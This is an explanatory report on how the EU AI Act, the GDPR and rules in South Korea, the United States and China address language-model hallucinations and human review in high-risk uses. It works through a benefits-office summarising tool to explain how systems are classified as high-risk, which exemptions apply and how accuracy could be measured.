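# Hallucination controls and human review in the regulation of high-risk AI

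## What a hallucination is and whom the rules bind

A hallucination is a statement in a language model's output that reads as fact but is false or lacks support in the source it should reflect. Hallucinations matter most where organisations use language models in decisions about people's health, income or legal rights. Many laws treat such uses as high-risk, meaning that errors could seriously harm health, safety or rights, and attach stricter duties to them. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which dates from 2024 and was amended in 2026. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Two requirements recur in the Act, other laws and professional rules: an AI system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and a person must be able to check and overrule its output.

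Suppose a public benefits office has a language model summarise each applicant's file, and a caseworker reads the summary before deciding whether to pay. One applicant lost her job when her employer closed. If the summary says she resigned, she may lose the benefit, and the false sentence will look like the correct ones around it.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that this procedure produces likely sequences of words without steering the model toward true ones. According to the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), training favours coherent text that suits its context over accurate text. Good grammar and a confident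 tone are therefore no evidence that a sentence is right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, as day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates in the requested format, all wrong. They attribute such errors to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing. Giving the model an applicant's file changes the probabilities of what it will write, usually a great deal, but it still generates text in the same way, and no step checks the finished sentence against the source page.

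### What counts and what does not

The definition contains two tests. A statement is tested for truth if the model had no source to work from, as with the birthday, and for support in the source if it had one, as with the applicant's file. Researchers often call these factuality and faithfulness, and some use "hallucination" only for failures of the second test. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Augenstein and colleagues in this usage. It distinguishes factuality, which must be judged against an outside authority on the facts, from hallucination, which is judged only against the evidence that the model should have used. This narrower meaning suits a benefits office, where the file is at hand, but works much less well for a chatbot that answers from its training. Rules on false output have to cover both.

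An unfaithful statement may contradict its source or add to it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of contradiction, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary says the regulator rejected it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of addition, in which a summary of an article about Paris says the city has the largest rainforest in Europe. Contradictions are often easier to detect. A caseworker can prove a contradiction with a single page of the file, but she has to go through the whole file to establish that a statement has no support.

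Several other faults look similar on the screen but need different remedies. Suppose a clerk typed the wrong closing date for the employer into the file, and the summary repeats it. The summary is false but faithful to the record, so the office has to correct the record, and improving the model will not help. A chatbot that repeats a falsehood from its training data is a different case. Kalai and colleagues mention a common rival definition of hallucination as output without grounding in the training data or the prompt, which would exclude such a falsehood. That definition makes some sense for a researcher studying models, but it is not much use to a caseworker or an applicant, because neither can inspect the training data and to them the answer is simply a false statement of fact.

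An omission is a failure to include something that should be there. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber distinguishes omissions from hallucinations and considers them among the most insidious errors, because a polished text still looks complete when something is missing. He attributes them partly to limits on how much text a model can take in and partly to poor weighting of the key facts. He also cites a patient safety analysis by Hose and colleagues in which omissions were the most frequent error. A regulator who counts only hallucinations could therefore miss a more common kind of error.

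A scoring system can be wrong in another way. If software gives an honest applicant a high probability of fraud, the number is an estimate, and nobody can refute it by checking the applicant's file. Its quality shows only over many cases, in how often high scores go to honest people. But if a language model reports a score of 0.8 when the scoring system produced 0.3, that report is a hallucination, whether or not 0.3 was a good estimate.

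Finally, some statements are judgements on which competent people differ, such as "The applicant has not made reasonable efforts to find work." A fact-checker can do little to settle such a judgement, but the applicant can contest it through reasons and an appeal. These judgements usually rest on facts, such as "she missed two appointments", and a model can hallucinate those.

Li and colleagues would find this definition too narrow. Their taxonomy also includes flattery, oversimplification and answers that suggest a consensus where none exists, and they argue that a regulator who looks only at accuracy will overlook such harms. These harms are real, but a legal duty needs something an inspector can test. An inspector can check whether the file supports a sentence, but mostly can't run a similar check for oversimplification. The narrow definition is harmless as long as nobody treats a low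 hallucination rate as proof that a summary is good.

### Three hard cases

A lawyer's brief may cite a real court decision for a rule that the decision does not contain. The reference is correct and a database search finds the case, but the citation is still a hallucination because it misstates what the court held. Li and colleagues list this error as misattribution, alongside the outright fabrication of sources. Misattribution is probably harder to catch, since somebody has to read the decision. Some citations fall in a grey zone because lawyers reasonably disagree about what the decision stands for, which makes the citation a contestable judgement.

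A true statement can also be a hallucination if the source does not support it. Suppose the summary of the applicant's file says that she cares for her mother, which is true, but no document in the file records it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) considers the related case of a correct statement without support in the training data, and classes it as a hallucination because the process that produced it failed. The statement in the summary should be classed the same way, because a caseworker cannot verify it and the next unsupported detail may well be false. A statement that follows from the source counts as supported, so a summary may give the applicant's age when the file gives only her date of birth. The task also matters, as *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* notes. If the caseworker had asked for general background on carers' benefits,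 knowledge from outside the file would have been welcome.

The third case is a summary that leaves out the decisive fact. Every sentence about the applicant's work history is correct, but the summary does not mention the letter announcing the employer's closure. Under the definition used here, this is an omission. It becomes a hallucination if the summary claims to be complete, for instance with the sentence "the file contains no explanation for the end of her employment". The distinction matters in practice because software that compares each sentence of a summary with the file can flag the false claim of completeness, but will miss the omission because there is no sentence to flag.

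### Providers, deployers and the people at either end

The AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The company that sells the summarising software is a provider, and the benefits office is a deployer. If the office commissions its own system and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes a provider as well, even if a contractor wrote all the code. Often another company trained the language model that the software company built into its product.

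Providers also define a system's intended purpose, which is the use they say it is for. Regulators determine that purpose from the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a provider describes its software as only a search tool in the manual but claims in a brochure that it "speeds up eligibility decisions", the brochure can therefore count against the provider.

The reviewer is the person who examines the output, here the caseworker. She works under the deployer's authority and is normally not a deployer herself. Affected people are those whom the decision concerns. Article 3 mentions them in its definition of AI literacy but does not define them. *Recital 58*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes people who apply for public benefits as typically dependent on those benefits and in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority. An applicant may never see the summary,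 which makes it hard for her to notice that it is wrong.

### Four kinds of rule

The rules that apply to these people differ in legal force. A statute such as the AI Act binds providers and deployers directly, and authorities can enforce it against them. Its recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles, are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

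Technical standards are voluntary, but in the EU they can carry considerable legal weight. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, legislators have confined many statutes to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the presumption applies only to what the standard covers.

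That limit matters at present because the first standard to appear covers a provider's quality management system, while the Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy and human oversight. The European standards bodies announced this first standard, EN 18286, in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Official Journal published its reference in October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A software company can follow EN 18286 fully and gain no presumption that its summaries are accurate. There is some dispute over how the remaining standards are developed, and in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to make the process more open.

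A regulator issues guidance to explain how it interprets the law. Organisations follow it because the regulator is likely to act on it, but a court may interpret the law differently. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are an example. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* summarised the draft guidelines while the Commission was still taking comments.

A professional duty binds the individual doctor or lawyer, whichever tool she uses, and a breach can lead to damages or discipline. Haber thinks these duties fit AI errors poorly, because the professions designed them for human mistakes and because liability regimes presume intentional misconduct. The second reason is overstated, since negligence depends on reasonable care and doesn't require intent. He also argues that the AI Act targets institutions and neglects individual professionals who use consumer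 tools. The Act's definition of a deployer does include natural persons, so it covers a lawyer in sole practice who uses a chatbot for work. Haber is still partly right, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and providers seldom market general chatbots for high-risk purposes. The professional duty may therefore be the only rule with much practical effect on that lawyer.

### The benefits office in two versions

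In the summary version of the example, the model indexes and summarises the documents in each file. The caseworker reads the summary, opens the documents and decides. In the recommendation version, the model also recommends whether to grant or refuse, with reasons.

Two systems can use the same model on the same file and still be classified differently under the law. In the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, while one that only summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits can fall outside that class. It does so only if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding, although offices buy summarising tools to reduce that work.

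The versions also differ in how an error affects the decision. If the summary version falsely reports that the applicant resigned, the caseworker still has to draw the conclusion herself, and may open the employer's letter while doing so. The recommendation version makes the same error and also recommends refusal because the applicant left work voluntarily. The caseworker now has to disagree with a finished decision, which leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

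An office can respond with two kinds of control. The first makes false output rarer, for example through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from documents that software fetches for the question, or abstention, in which the model declines to answer when its confidence is too low. The second is human review, which leaves the output as it is and relies on a person to find the errors before they do harm. The first may weaken the second. Li and colleagues argue that people verify less as a model becomes more accurate, so a caseworker who has read two hundred faultless summaries may be the least likely to check the next one against its file.

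## How a use comes to be classed as high-risk

The AI Act requires these controls mainly for high-risk systems. If the benefits office's software is classed as high-risk, its provider must meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight, and the office has its own duties as deployer. Most of these duties do not apply to software outside that class, even if its summaries are often wrong.

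Article 6 of the EU AI Act sets out the test. The main guide to it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which gives examples for each area of use. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

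Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. In *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, however, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to follow them. The draft predates the July 2026 amendment, so a few passages are already out of date.

### What the system is and what it is for

The Act covers only AI systems, which Article 3 defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A language model meets this definition, but the European Commission points out that some automated decision-making systems do not. A program that refuses everyone above an income limit set by an official is probably outside the Act, however many people it refuses.

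The next step is to consider the system's intended purpose. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so a tool intended for deciding benefit claims is high-risk before any office uses it.

General-purpose systems are harder to classify, because the same chatbot can draft an email or assess a benefit claim. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the system is high-risk. The Commission considers this most likely where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion has to be concrete and the same in the manual, the contract and the advertising. Terms of service that forbid benefits decisions do not exclude that use if the provider's website shows a caseworker making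 such decisions with the chatbot.

This reading is open to challenge, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside that purpose. A provider that has never mentioned benefits could argue that it has not specified any such purpose. Taken literally, paragraph 12 would make most general assistants high-risk until their providers rewrote their documents. Because that is easy to do, providers would probably add more exclusions, and few additional systems would meet the high-risk requirements.

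The exclusions would still move responsibility to the customer. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. If a benefits office bought a general chatbot whose terms clearly exclude benefits decisions, then set it up to recommend whether to grant or refuse claims, the office would owe the duties of a provider for a model it did not build and probably could not inspect.

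### The product route

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first, set out in Article 6(1), covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Annex I lists these laws. The AI system must be a safety component of such a product, or be the product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it against the legal requirements.

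A component can qualify as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would cause harm. The European Commission gives the example of household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only learns when the family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst a failure could cause is a cold house or a higher bill.

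The July amendment wrote part of this reasoning into the Act. Under the new paragraphs of Article 6, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems that serve only non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control are no longer safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The general definition in Article 3 also covers danger to property, but the new exception does not mention it. A convenience feature that could damage a kitchen without injuring anyone may therefore no longer count as a safety component, although it would have under the May draft.

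Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an independent body if it applies harmonised standards in full. The European Commission holds that taking this option does not change the product's risk class, and cites a recital of the 2025 toy safety regulation to the same effect.

For some products, the classification has little direct effect. Section B of Annex I covers cars, aircraft, trains and, since the amendment, products under the 2023 Machinery Regulation. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to these products, and the detailed AI requirements have to come through each sector's own law. None of this affects the benefits office, because its software is not a regulated product.

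### The eight areas of Annex III

Article 6(2) covers systems that are high-risk because of the decisions they serve. Annex III groups them into eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
5. essential services, whether public or private, and public benefits
6. law enforcement
7. border control, asylum and migration
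8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses that the Annex lists for that area. In the fifth area, the uses are deciding on public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and handling emergency calls.

Point 5(a), on public benefits, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission interprets it broadly, to include unemployment benefit, housing support and childcare. A system that only assesses eligibility is covered even if somebody else makes the award. Software that flags claims for possible fraud is also covered, even though a case handler then investigates, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Point 5(b), on creditworthiness,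 instead makes an express exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission considers tax relief neither a benefit nor a service, so point 5(a) does not cover it.

### Four exemptions

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) sets four conditions, and meeting one of them is enough:

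- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that the pupil has applied for.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, as when a writing assistant tidies the language of a manager's finished promotion report without changing the rating.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Checking a teacher's marks for inconsistencies is the Act's own example.
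- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, it does not read "improve" to cover software that checks an official's decision and proposes a substantially different one. But a provider whose system meets a condition does not have to prove separately that the system is harmless. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain.

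"Preparatory" is the most important of these words for language models, since much of their office work is preparing material for other people. In paragraphs 103 to 108, the European Commission explains that a preparatory task comes before the actual assessment and has very little influence on it. Typical examples are indexing, searching and linking documents. Whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the decision and how close it comes to the final human judgement. Output that informs a caseworker must be general and supplementary, so a system that produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case is not performing a preparatory task.

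In the Commission's example, a tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can be exempt because it does not analyse the individual case. A chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk because its answers shape the decision. A chatbot that answers factual questions about the applicant, such as her age, can be exempt if the official must also review the information behind the answers. These examples are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "general" input, since an applicant's age is specific to her case and may settle the outcome where a benefit has an age limit. The Commission seems to care more about whether the system evaluates a fact than about how much the decision depends on it.

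That is a weakness in dealing with hallucinations, because a false fact in neutral language can do as much damage as a bad evaluation, and the reader may be less likely to question it.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It has to document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, where a deployer can look it up. A market surveillance authority that disagrees can require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can penalize the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them. Until an authority requires compliance, neither the provider nor the deployer has the high-risk duties of Chapter III for that system, as the European Commission confirms.

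### Profiling removes the exemptions

A system that profiles people does not qualify for any of the four exemptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work.

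Handling personal data counts as profiling only if it involves evaluating a person's characteristics. The European Commission says that simply classifying people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement. The person profiled may be someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to find departures from its usual hiring decisions. This could fit the exemption for detecting patterns, but the software loses the exemption because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

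For the benefits office, the classification depends on how the summary is worded. "She missed two appointments" reports something from the file, but "She is unreliable and unlikely to keep a job" evaluates her. A provider that designs its software to write evaluations like this has built a profiling tool, regardless of the product's name.

### Adding a person or splitting the system

The European Commission says in paragraphs 70 and 71 that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve every output. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which a human approver does not change. Article 14 requires human oversight for systems already in the class, so it would be odd if having it took a system out.

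The person's role can still be evidence of what the software does. If a caseworker reads the documents and forms her own view, this helps to show that the software performs only a preparatory or narrow procedural task, but her approval of finished recommendations does not. The Commission's position is defensible, but the distinction is awkward because a provider cannot earn an exemption by adding a requirement for human review, yet several of the Commission's exempt examples depend on one.

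Under paragraph 75, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, so splitting a system into harmless-looking parts does not avoid high-risk classification either. The same applies to AI agents that act in a linked sequence. Suppose one agent collects an applicant's documents, another summarises them and a third proposes a decision. The collecting agent might be exempt if an office used it alone, but in this chain it is part of a high-risk system.

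In a border-control example, one component calculates how often travellers on particular routes overstay, without identifying anyone. A simple rules program, which is not AI, applies those rates to named travellers and sends some of them for extra checks. The combination is high-risk, although neither component would be by itself. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure output that materially influences an individual case.

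### Classifying the benefits office and two other tools

The version of the benefits system that makes recommendations is high-risk, like the unemployment benefit tool in the European Commission's examples. It falls within point 5(a) because it evaluates an applicant's eligibility for a public benefit, and the exemption for preparatory work does not apply because it proposes an outcome. If the provider sold the summariser and the recommender as two modules to be used together, the office would still have one high-risk system.

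The summary version also falls within point 5(a), because the caseworker bases her decision on it. Like the summariser of medical reports, it can be exempt as a narrow procedural and preparatory tool if she must review the relevant documents before she decides. The European Commission also exempts software that transcribes and summarises an interview with an applicant, if the case handler was present and can check the summary.

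This exemption is open to challenge. Paragraph 76 of the draft denies it to components of a high-risk system that feed directly into the examination of an individual case with material influence, and a summary does feed directly into that examination. The Commission also exempts tools that file asylum or visa documents only if they do not omit items or rank them by importance. No useful summary could meet that condition, because a summary has to select. The best way to reconcile these passages is probably to emphasize the caseworker's own reading, because the summary's selection matters much less if she has read the employer's letter herself.

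In its migration examples, the European Commission comes close to making hallucination a ground for losing the exemption. It allows neutral summaries of interviews, but not if the system adds anything that is not in the applicant's statements. A provider would reply that classification depends on intended purpose, and that it never intended its software to invent anything. That argument should succeed for an occasional error, but it is less convincing when the provider's own tests show that the software regularly adds unsupported details.

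The office's summariser is exempt because a caseworker reads the file, but the exemption also removes the high-risk duties that would require the provider and the office to make her review effective. The instructions may tell her to open the documents, but if she stops doing so when her workload is heavy, the summary becomes the real basis of her decisions while the system stays registered as exempt. An authority could perhaps argue that the office has changed the system's intended purpose and become a provider under Article 25. The draft does not settle whether habitually skipping the file amounts to such a change.

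A tool that ranks CVs is much easier to classify. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission classes a tool that scores candidates or names a "top 5" as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their choice. Such a tool usually also profiles candidates, since it uses their personal data to predict how well they would do the job. Software that extracts information from CVs into a searchable database can be exempt, provided it leaves recruiters to evaluate the candidates.

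A tool that sorts visa documents can also be exempt, although point 7(c) covers assistance with examining visa applications. The European Commission accepts a tool that scans each file, converts it into text, places documents in fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. The tool must not hide documents, label them as more or less useful, suggest next steps or comment on credibility. Software that highlights word-for-word differences between two statements by the same applicant is also acceptable, but it loses the exemption if it marks a difference as a credibility concern.

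### The postponement

None of these classifications triggers the high-risk duties yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Regulation is dated 8 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I.

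The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared. Without the others, a provider has to guess what level of accuracy an inspector will accept. Member States were also behind in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission's guidance on classification was late too, so under the original timetable a provider would have received a non-binding draft less than eleven weeks before the duties began.

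One argument against postponing these duties is that, for another sixteen months, benefits applicants whom a high-risk system wrongly refuses will lack their protection, although other laws, including data protection law, will still apply. Another is that the Act's requirements were meant to be workable without harmonised standards. Industry experts also do much of the work in standards committees, and postponing a law because its standards are late gives industry less reason to hurry with the next ones.

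The delay may also have a lasting effect because of the rule for existing systems. As the European Commission explains, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. The May draft sets the cut-off for this exemption at 2 August 2026, the original start date. If the cut-off moves with the new dates, every system sold during the delay will be exempt on the same terms. The benefits office would benefit less from this change, since providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

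The amendment postponed both requirements such as accuracy and the deployer's duty to assign competent people to oversee a system. The delay is reasonable for the first group, because the missing standards leave uncertainty about how to comply. It is harder to justify for the oversight duty, which an office can carry out without any European standard.

### "High-impact" AI in South Korea and the United States

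Other governments also define a class of AI by the decisions it affects. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classes a system as "high-impact" if it operates in a listed field and could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, loan screening and decisions by public bodies about access to public services. The government can add fields by decree.

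The Korean test therefore makes the potential for serious harm part of the definition, whereas the EU presumes that potential from the use and then allows exemptions. Under the Korean wording, the recommendation version of the benefits system and the CV-ranking tool would probably be high-impact, and a simple document sorter probably would not. The summary version is again doubtful. A Korean company has to assess its own system in advance, as an EU provider does, but it can also ask the science ministry to confirm the result. This would help the maker of a summariser who cannot tell whether it is high-impact.

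The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs the US federal government's own use of AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. It also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding eligibility for federal benefits, though an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

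"Principal basis" sounds narrower than the EU's "materially influence". A ranking that is one of several inputs to a hiring decision could meet the EU test but not the American one. However, for summaries the American test may reach further in practice, because the agency that classifies the system also uses it and can consider what its staff actually do. If caseworkers decide from the summary alone, the summary is the principal basis for the decision, whatever instructions the vendor gives about opening the file. The memorandum's main limit is that it binds only federal agencies. States run unemployment insurance, so a state benefits office would have to look to state law. Some state laws use related terms such as "consequential" decisions.

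### The objection to fixed lists

The usual objection to classification by list is that it misses harmful uses and catches harmless ones. The European Commission's draft supplies examples of both. Pricing health insurance with AI is on the Annex III list, but pricing home or car insurance is not, although a driver who cannot afford car insurance may lose a job she has to drive to. The Commission also considers software that sends job applicants a personalised acknowledgement email to be within the recruitment use, but exempts it as a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document the exemption and register the software in the EU database.

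Defenders of lists reply that a provider can look up its intended use before it builds anything, and an inspector can check the classification. An open test of "serious risk" would leave the first judgement to the provider, which has the most to gain from a low rating. The exemptions exclude many harmless uses, and the Commission must review the list every year. Under Article 7, it can add a use whose risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed, taking into account how dependent people are on the outcome and how easily they can reverse it. It can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk.

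The reply is convincing about predictability but less so about gaps. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so covering a harmful use outside them requires new legislation. The exemptions also bring back some of the self-assessment that the list was supposed to limit. A provider of benefits software can easily establish that its product is on the list, but it must also judge whether the product's summaries "materially influence" the caseworker. That depends on how she uses them, and the provider has to decide before she has read any.

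## What the law requires about false output

If the benefits office's software is high-risk, its provider will be responsible for false sentences under the AI Act from December 2027. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems treat hallucination as a matter of accuracy, without using the word "hallucination", and the Act does not define accuracy. EU data protection law and China's rules on generative AI also treat hallucination as a matter of accuracy.

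The rules differ in how much error they allow. Article 15 of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". The GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". China's 2023 measures require providers to take effective steps to "improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content", as translated by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Read literally, only the GDPR requires a statement to be true, while the AI Act requires enough accuracy for the purpose and the Chinese measures require an effort to improve accuracy.

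### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, adopt measures against them, and repeat these steps as data come in from customers. For the benefits system, one obvious risk is that it gives a false reason for why a job ended, which could lead the office to refuse a valid claim. The provider also has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which surely includes a caseworker not opening the documents when she is busy.

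Article 9(5) of the Act requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Some risk may remain, but it must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider of a benefits system makes that judgement itself, because Article 43 lets it assess conformity without an outside body.

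The law accepts some hallucinations, but a provider must first make any feasible design changes that would prevent them, and cannot instead rely on telling users in the manual to "check all output". What counts as feasible will change over time, since Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A rate of false statements that is acceptable one year may therefore be hard to defend two years later.

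The provider must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which means choosing the pass mark before seeing the results. Article 15 requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life and the provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the accuracy the deployer can expect, any known circumstances that could lower it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

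The provider must keep collecting evidence after the sale. Article 17 requires its quality management to include a monitoring system, and Article 12 requires the AI system to be able to keep logs. If the provider has reason to think the AI system no longer meets the requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform deployers.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into 87 separate obligations and had four AI specialists classify them. Most required a process or a document, and only a minority directly addressed a risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. That is a fair criticism of the Act as a guide to engineering, but a documentation duty can still have a practical effect, because once a provider has declared an error rate,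 an inspector or a customer can test the product against it.

### What the benefits provider would have to measure

Accuracy is easy to define for software that sorts claims into two categories. Each claim has one right answer, and accuracy is the share the software gets right. A summary is harder to score because it contains dozens of statements, can be right in many wordings, and has no fixed number of things to get right. The provider has to decide what to count, and that choice can greatly change the measured accuracy.

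Suppose a typical summary contains 40 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct. The chance that all 40 are correct is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%. The provider could truthfully declare either that the system is "99% accurate" or that a third of its summaries contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult files, so the share of summaries with an error would probably be somewhat lower than a third, but still far higher than 1%.

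Neither figure distinguishes a misspelt street name from a false statement that the applicant resigned. Neither counts omissions, so a provider could improve its score by making the summaries shorter and vaguer. An average can also hide poor performance for some groups, such as applicants whose files contain handwritten letters or documents in another language.

A useful test would focus on the facts that decide eligibility, such as income, household, employment dates and the reason a job ended. Experienced caseworkers could compare a few hundred summaries with the case files and record how many misstate one of these facts and how many leave one out. For the recommendation version, they would also count wrongful refusals, which harm applicants, separately from wrongful grants, which cost public money. A public benchmark score could not replace this test because hallucination rates vary too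 much with the task.

The size of the test matters too. If the caseworkers check 300 summaries and find no false reason for the end of a job, the true error rate could still be about 1%. (With no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) In an office that handles 20,000 claims a year, that rate would affect 200 people a year. A provider that declares "no errors found" should also declare how many summaries were checked.

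Articles 13 and 15 do not prescribe any of these measures. The plural "metrics" in their text leaves room for several, but a provider might still choose the flattering per-statement figure. An authority could object that the instructions must contain "complete, correct and clear information", and that a benefits office needs more than a figure of 99% per statement.

A figure such as "99% accurate" in the manual may also lead caseworkers to check less. Li and colleagues warn about this effect of rising accuracy. Declaring the error rate per summary, which sounds much less reassuring, seems a better response to this risk than declaring nothing.

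For monitoring, the provider would continue the same measurements in live use. It could collect caseworkers' corrections, but these show only the errors that somebody noticed, so it would also need an independent check of a random sample. It should repeat the original test whenever the supplier of the underlying language model releases a new version, since the declared figures apply only to the old one.

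### The missing accuracy standard

A harmonised standard was supposed to settle some of these choices. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for "accuracy specifications", and will check the resulting standard against the Act before submitting it for reference in the Official Journal. Schnitzer and colleagues say the harmonised standards for high-risk systems are still in progress and at risk of delay.

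Even the finished standard will probably not state how many false sentences a benefits summary may contain. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says it may not be possible to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The Centre expects general requirements instead. A provider would have to show that its chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate, measure them reliably and document the evidence. Narrower standards for some types of system, including language processing, were also under development when the Centre wrote the brief.

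That division of labour is sensible, because an error rate that is tolerable for a visa itinerary is too high for a drug dose. But it means providers waiting for a number may never get one. Until a standard is available, Article 17 requires providers to describe in their quality management systems the other means they use to comply.

### The GDPR and noyb's complaints

The GDPR covers false output about people even if the system is not high-risk, and the AI Act leaves it in force. It therefore already applies to the exempt summariser too.

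Article 5(1)(d) sets one requirement about results and another about effort, and the two are in tension. Personal data must be accurate, and the organisation responsible for the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, having regard to the purpose of the processing.

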